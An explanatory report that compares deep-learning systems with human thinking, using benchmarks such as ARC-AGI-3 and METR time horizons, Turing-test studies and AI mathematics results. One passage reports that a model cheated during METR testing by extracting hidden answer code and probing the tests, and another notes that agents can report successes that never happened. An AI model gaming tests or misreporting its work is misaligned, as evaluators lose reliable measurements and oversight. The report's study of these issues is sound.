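# Whether deep learning can match or surpass human thinking, and whether AI can still be treated as a mere tool

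## What is being compared: neural networks, human abilities and tools

Deep learning is a method of making computer programs. The programmer supplies examples and a way of measuring error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until the error is small. The resulting programs, called neural networks, can now do many things that until recently only people could do, such as hold conversations, write software, solve hard mathematics problems and win at board games.

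People disagree about whether deep learning programs can do as well as human thinkers, or better, and about whether these programs are still tools. People have always treated computers as tools, but some now doubt that the word fits a program that works for hours on its own towards a goal somebody typed in one sentence. People tend to mix the two questions, citing a result about a program's ability as proof of whether it is a tool.

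### How training sets the weights

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength (or weight) of the connection it came through, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common function today turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, and a network with many layers is called deep.

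The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the first layers of a network for images might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. People don't program these edge detectors by hand. They design the rule for changing the network's connections, and the data determine what those connections become. Older AI instead applied hand-designed rules of inference to hand-designed symbols, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe in *Deep Learning for AI*.

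The lecture notes in Boston University's *Neural Networks I* give an example of a network with one input, one middle unit and one output unit. The input is 1 and the correct output is 0. The first weight is 1 and the middle unit's bias is 0.5, so the middle unit gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The second weight is −2 and the output unit's bias is 1, so the network's output is −2 × 1.5 + 1 = −2. The loss, which measures the error, is half the square of the difference between −2 and 0, or ½ × 2² = 2.

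Which way should the first weight move? Raise it by 0.01 and the loss goes up from 2 to about 2.04, roughly four times the change in the weight. The slope is 4, so the weight should come down. The procedure subtracts a small fraction of the slope, in this case 0.05 of it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope = 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8

That change alone would bring the output from −2 to −1.6. The procedure also adjusts the other weight and the two biases by the same rule, and all four changes together bring the output to −0.935 and the loss to 0.437. Training repeats this step over a great many examples until the loss stops improving.

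Nudging each weight in turn to find its slope would take far too long in a large network. Backpropagation works backwards from the error and finds every slope with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs, and even then a typical system might have had hundreds of millions of them. The arithmetic stays this simple as networks grow, but people lose the ability to look at the weights and say what the program will do. Researchers still understand the inner workings of large models poorly.

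### From predicting text to acting

A language model starts out as a network trained on text to predict the next word. Doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, as the science journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. To predict the last line of a worked sum, for instance, a program more or less has to get the sum right.

This first stage, pre-training, produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it further with selected examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. With an automatic check, the model has only the score to learn from and no human answer to copy, so it may find a method nobody demonstrated. Developers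 have also used reinforcement learning to get models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics, science and programming.

Even so, a language model by itself takes in text, gives out text and stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that it becomes an agent only inside a layer of other software, the harness, which supplies at least memory and tools. The basic mechanism is a loop. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model's output names a command, such as one to run the tests. Ordinary software runs them, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which names the next command. This repeats until the job is done or a limit is reached.

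Definitions of a harness vary. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four requirements: the loop, the tools, some management of what goes into the model's limited window of text, and controls that work even if the model does not follow its instructions. Without such controls, De Macedo argues, an agent can report a success that never happened without anyone being able to detect it.

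What a model achieves depends heavily on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile programming on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model completed one task in the first harness and six in the second, and the comparison did not control for computing power. The same paper gives stronger evidence from a set of 169 programming tasks, on which a package of changes to the harness, with the model fixed, raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Time and money also matter. In one comparison, a model working as a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game, while a fuller harness with several agents took 6 hours and $200 to produce a working one.

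### "Match", "surpass" and "tool"

A claim that a network matches people is definite only if it specifies the task, the people and the conditions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The task was a set of six problems with known solutions, the people were exceptionally gifted school pupils rather than professional mathematicians, and the conditions resembled those of the competition. Each of these details limits what the result shows, because changing any of them might have changed the outcome.

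A network matches a stated group of people when it does about as well as they do on the same task under stated conditions, and surpasses them when it does clearly better. For an agent, the conditions include the harness, because the model and the harness produce the score together.

"Human thinking" covers far more than any one task. Musser distinguishes the level of a skill from its breadth. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they are uneven across tasks, and the same system can excel at something difficult and fail at something that looks easy. Outperforming people on many tasks therefore doesn't establish that a system surpasses human thinking in general, though a few failures on easy tasks don't invalidate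 its successes on others.

This report starts from the everyday meaning of "tool", a thing somebody uses to get something done, although philosophers have proposed stricter tests. The purpose is the user's, and the user normally gets the credit or blame. This definition doesn't limit how powerful a tool can be. A crane can lift far more than any person and is still a tool. So an AI system's high performance would not, by itself, make it something other than a tool.

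De Macedo traces the word "harness" to the tack of a draught horse. In his comparison, the model is the horse, strong but without direction, and the harness turns its strength into work. The comparison is an odd one for anyone who wants to call the whole system an instrument, because people use horses, but a horse can bolt.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken instructions from punched cards. He never completed it. Ada Lovelace, who published a long set of notes on the design in 1843, warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

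This is an early statement of the tool view, the position that machines are instruments and that all agency lies with the people who make and use them. People who quote it sometimes overlook that Lovelace expected the operator to supply the method, but not to know the answer in advance. In the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations.

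Alan Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, addressed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He granted that she had seen no evidence that the engine could be original, but this does not show that no machine could be. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that a person's original work may itself grow out of what they were taught.

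Turing's best-known answer to Lovelace is his weakest. He wrote that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency", but admitted that this was largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. Lovelace could have accepted all of this, since someone who knows every step of a long sum may still be surprised by the total. The answer does count against the cruder idea that anyone who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them.

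Turing gives the reply that bears on neural networks at the end of his paper. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, instead of writing a program to simulate an adult mind. In what is an outline of reinforcement learning, a reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. He added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He expected that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which makes it strange to say that the machine can do only what we know how to order.

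Turing also addressed how a machine can learn if its rules completely describe how it will react. His answer was that the basic rules stay fixed and only lesser, temporary ones change. Likewise, in the worked example above, the rule of subtracting a fraction of the slope stays fixed while the weight changes from 1 to 0.8.

Turing has turned out to be right about method. The engineers who train a large network do not know what series of operations it will use to solve a problem, so the condition that Lovelace set no longer holds. Her remark still holds in part, because people choose the examples, the measure of error and the score. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (Chai and Railton, 2025), calls the old view that programs yield only what people build or feed into them "increasingly out of date". But it notes that for now people mostly set the goals of AI agents,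 and that the agents' freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans.

### Four questions, and a chess program

Much of the modern argument treats four separate questions as one: what a system can do, how it does it, whether it wants anything, and who is responsible for what it does. A chess program is a good example for separating them because few people have strong feelings about it.

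AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess at championship level and has produced entirely new moves. Its ability is therefore easy to establish, though that ability is confined to a few board games.

AlphaZero started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. According to Chai and Railton, its developers argued that it got better as they removed human input. Earlier programs also beat the best human players, but they relied heavily on judgements about good and bad positions that engineers had written in. Someone who saw only the results could not tell which kind of program had won, much less whether either one played the way a grandmaster does.

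AlphaZero's behaviour is directed at the goal of winning. If an opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it takes another. But people fixed that goal, and the program cannot decide to lose on purpose to encourage a child, or to give up chess. Accounts of agency differ on how much this matters. Chai and Railton are willing to call even a robotic vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as its limited capacities are kept in mind, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that it has wishes.

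If a chess player secretly consults a program on a phone during a tournament, the organisers hold the player responsible and impose a punishment. They do not need to know how strong the program was, how it learned or whether it had aims of its own.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. A dog plainly wants things but cannot play chess, and its owner is liable if it bites someone.

These questions are still related. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the vehicle works out the route and brakes without asking. That autonomy makes the taxi useful, but as Chai and Railton point out, it comes with a loss of human control. The more a system can do from a short instruction, the less the person who gave the instruction can foresee, and foresight is one of the things people consider when deciding whom to blame. A system's abilities are therefore relevant to who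 should answer for a harm, even if they cannot settle the matter alone.

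## How to compare a network with people fairly

A fair comparison takes five steps. The tester chooses a task, chooses the people, gives both sides the same conditions, makes sure the network has not already seen the answers, and reports the quality, reliability and cost of the performance. A mistake at any step can make a network look much better or worse than it is, but most mistakes leave signs that a reader can look for.

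Two tests serve as examples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* how it built and scored them. METR, a research non-profit, uses software tasks and grades each one by how long skilled people take to do it.

### Choosing the task

The task should test the ability the claim is about. ARC Prize wants to measure how quickly a player learns something new, so its designers made games that rely only on things like objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out language, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". METR wants to measure skill at software work, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are self-contained and have success criteria a program can check.

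Most real work is messier than the tasks used in tests. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Such a drop suggests that the task was too narrow to support the claim.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went beyond checkable tasks. In one exercise, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

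### Choosing the people

"Human level" can refer to very different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for visual games and puzzles, compares AI with 486 members of the public who took ARC-AGI-3, 106 people recruited online who played another set of games, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree who tried a set of visual puzzles. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A program could easily beat the average member of the public at a software task and lose to METR's professionals.

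The tester must also decide which member of the group sets the standard. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player after finding a level on which one unlucky early choice could make the shortest solution impossible.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of its games, which is true of people taken together, but the typical participant failed more often than not. The claim means that at least two people, out of ten or so, finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and its figures add up to only 145 plays, or 42%, that ended with the game solved. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two out of 14 solved another.

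METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, using the geometric mean to limit the influence of one very slow worker. Leaving out people who gave up makes a task look quicker than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the models' results rose by 28–47%. METR points out an error in the other direction, which is that the people it hires are new to each task and so probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day.

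Sometimes there is no human measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no valid human times, so an expert's value was used instead.

### Equalising time, tools and attempts

ARC Prize gave people and programs the same information. Each person played a game once, with no instructions beyond the available actions. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI.

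Other conditions differed. A person had to stop after 30 minutes, whereas ARC Prize stops a program once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can compute a great deal between moves. The people had no scratch pad and could not write programs. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let the model GPT-6 Astra write programs, and for a maze game with guards it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

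People and networks can't be tested under completely equal conditions, because people get tired and can't erase their memory of a first attempt before a second. A tester can at least report the remaining differences and run the same model under more than one set of conditions to see how much those differences matter.

A harness can greatly affect a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 when they had access to only three of the games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% both times. The model could evidently make sense of the coloured grids with the right help, but the harness did not help on every game.

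### Keeping the answers out of training

A network that has trained on a test question may simply reproduce the answer. Test makers usually keep their questions secret to prevent this, as ARC Prize did for part of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Secrecy isn't always enough, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train a network on millions of them. The test puzzles will then resemble ones the network has trained on, even though it hasn't trained on the test puzzles themselves.

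ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as plain numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its written reasoning, the model still labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, though how much that material raised the score is unknown.

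For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones different from them. It uses 55 private games to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks, and guards the other 55 more closely. It never counts scores on the public games as official results. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying moves that people made.

Answers can also leak during the test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. In another task, it submitted trial solutions with hidden code designed to reveal the tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the model's result depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. Readers who suspect a leak can check whether the score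 falls sharply on fresh questions and whether the testers say how they handled cheating.

### Reporting reliability and cost

A model's score varies from run to run, so if a company tests it several times and publishes the best result, that result will overstate how well the model usually does.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a draft for journalists had put it at 98.6%, and OpenAI changed five other figures after publication. The reported rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, harness and run. This is a reason to publish the variation along with the score.

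A fair comparison should also report cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Most of that money paid for their time, though. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

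### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. Each game has several levels. For every level that a program finishes, the score is

level score = (human baseline ÷ program's actions)²

ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public, about ten per game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts, according to ARC Prize's documentation.

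A program's score on a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number it took, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a program that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes programs that find the answer by trying everything. The score for each level is capped at 115%, which gives some credit for beating the baseline without letting one lucky shortcut dominate.

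Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a program matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 47%

A game score cannot exceed 100%, and the final score is the average over all games. A program that scores 50% might have solved every game, using about 1.4 times as many actions as the median finisher, so the score should not be read as the share of games solved.

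### From under 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was ahead, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's technical report, which uses the median baseline, puts Opus ahead with 0.50%. These differences are too small to show which model was better, but the low scores support the conclusion that all of the models were very poor at learning these games without special help.

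The recordings show how models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of them. The models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. It made the same mistake in the second level and never recovered.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it answers, including these four, with the cost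 of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |

With the adapter, Astra did better at the lowest setting than it did at the highest setting without it.

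Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores, because ARC Prize tests them all with the same standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that harness. News reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Astra used a different harness for that score, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Sol might also have gained a lot from a better harness, since one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

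The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, together with software that preserves its reasoning, learns these games at least about as efficiently as the median successful player. The result is legitimate because the adapter contains no strategies for ARC-AGI-3 and any developer can use the features it relies on. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who do not lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

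ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people took. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It therefore needed less experience of a game than the median finisher, which is a stricter standard than the median participant. The result does not show that Astra needed less computing or energy, or that it would beat the best human players.

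ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledges that Astra has passed this test of efficiency. But it does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI.

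### Time horizons

Once models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that in principle has no fixed maximum. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

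The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR normally runs a model six times on each task and then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

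log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, and the log on the left is the natural logarithm. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls off each time the tasks double in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero. When p is 80%, it is log 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives

50% horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

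80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) ÷ β)

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. If success falls off slowly with length, they lie far apart.

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of more than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of about 14. Someone who wanted the work done properly four times out of five could have trusted that model with only about an hour's work, even though its 50% figure was nearly two working days.

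METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, then put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

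The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour week is Astra's 50% horizon, and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for Opus 4.6 in February, its 80% horizon would be just under three hours. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much the success rate matters to a claim about a week's work.

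The trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Tenfold increases in horizon may still differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

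Time horizons on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam derived the estimates from another index of AI ability, so the exact ratios may be off, but gaps that large are hard to explain by measurement error alone.

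### A hundred steps without a mistake

Simple arithmetic suggests why long tasks are hard. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per step it would be 90%. A barely noticeable improvement in each step therefore makes a big difference to a long job.

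Steps are independent when the chance of getting one right is the same whatever happened on the others. In practice, steps often aren't independent. An agent that tests its work can catch mistakes before they do damage. If it repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. But an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows, as happened when Opus 4.7 finished a level with a false idea of what clicking did.

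Mistakes can also cluster. A model that cannot read a certain type of file will fail on jobs that involve many such files and may do well on all the others. It could still average 99% per step but would complete far more than 37% of its jobs.

METR's figures show that real failures don't follow the simple formula. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For Opus 4.6 it would be 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR measured 1 hour 3 minutes. Some fairly short tasks must be hard for these models for reasons other than length.

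Results from repeated runs support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the sets of repeated runs, which covered 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates predicted by the kind of curve METR uses.

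This matters to anyone who plans to retry when a model fails. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But if the model always gets a particular job wrong, retrying won't help.

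## Where networks match or exceed people, and where they fall short

Games and software tasks each test a narrow range of abilities. To cover the whole range, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades two language models on every item in a list of human mental abilities from psychology. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on about a century of data showing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now draw on this theory.

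### A profile in ten parts

The list has ten abilities, and each is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
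| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning consist of 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for adaptation. The example task for adaptation is a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from hearing which cards were right.

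The parts that make up GPT-5's other scores are just as uneven. It got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm. It got 4 out of 6 for producing ideas and words fluently from what it had learned, but 0 out of 4 for not making things up.

These scores come from human judgment, not a fixed exam. The paper describes tasks with examples, and a person decides whether a model can do them. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two graders could give the same model different scores. A full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a degree.

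The total is the least informative number in the table, because a model with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storing memories would still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally and add the scores. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, both models in the table would get zero.

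The profile is also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. At least one of GPT-5's zeros is probably out of date, because the task it failed, like ARC-AGI-3, requires inferring unstated rules from feedback, which GPT-6 Astra can do. The profile also cannot register later progress in mathematics, because its questions stop at calculus and school competitions, and GPT-5 already had full marks on them.

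### Conversation

In Turing's test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to pass for the human, and the interrogator must decide which one is. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who served as interrogators and human witnesses. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

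Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The figure was 36% when the instructions only told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56% with the persona and 38% without it. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

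A rate of 50% would have meant that interrogators couldn't tell the difference. At 73%, they did worse than chance, and this was true in both groups of participants. A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version in which the interrogator talked to only one witness. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and real people 67% of the time.

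The interrogators' questions limit what the 2025 result can show. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They caught the machine most often by saying something bizarre or typing a command to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. They also tended to be right when they judged the witness who didn't know something to be the human, so a machine has to hide some of what it has learned to pass as a person.

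The experiment is good evidence that a language model can imitate a stranger in a chat of about eight messages. It did not test whether a model could do so for a month with somebody determined to find out. The drop from 73% to 36% suggests that much of the success came from a well-chosen character, which Jones and Bergen picked after a pilot with five sets of instructions and seven models.

### Mathematics

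AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. The best AI systems of 2025 had missed one problem. Seven of the 666 human contestants in 2026 also had perfect scores.

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems are not designed to be solved in a few hours. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), every system got one attempt per problem without human help, and about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Wrong answers could score below zero, to discourage bluffing.

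GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that runs Astra and several other models, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous round, in June, the best model got six or seven right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The fifth system in the October round ran on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, and every answer it submitted had major errors. Claims that AI matches mathematicians therefore apply only to the best systems.

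The referees were less impressed with the writing. They judged that only four of Astra's ten answers gave adequate credit to earlier work, and they gave negative marks to a third of ProofCouncil's answers for how they explained the argument. A mathematician who handed in work with these faults would be asked to rewrite it, even where the proof was right.

First Proof's problems all had known solutions, whereas OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 unsolved problems. It published results on 372 of them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That amounts to full solutions for about 6% of the problems posed, which is a low share, but of problems that any mathematician could have tried and none had solved.

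Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a fast computer might find by luck. Most of the others were general proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved.

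### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but the gaps between them are irregular. Bernhard Riemann connected these irregularities to the zeta function and conjectured that, apart from some trivial ones, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known estimate.

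On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks.

The first check was whether the code stated the hypothesis correctly, because a proof of a different theorem would be worthless. Lean's shared library of mathematics already contained a version of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was the library's version. Finally, several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these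 programs have been proved never to accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

So the theorem is true, but Claude did not prove it alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge says he began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another that offered a chance of combining two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work.

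Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at proving the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it did improve the lower bound on how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. Mathematicians working without AI had failed for more than 160 years. The proof is therefore best credited to people and the model together, though the model may have improved between the two attempts.

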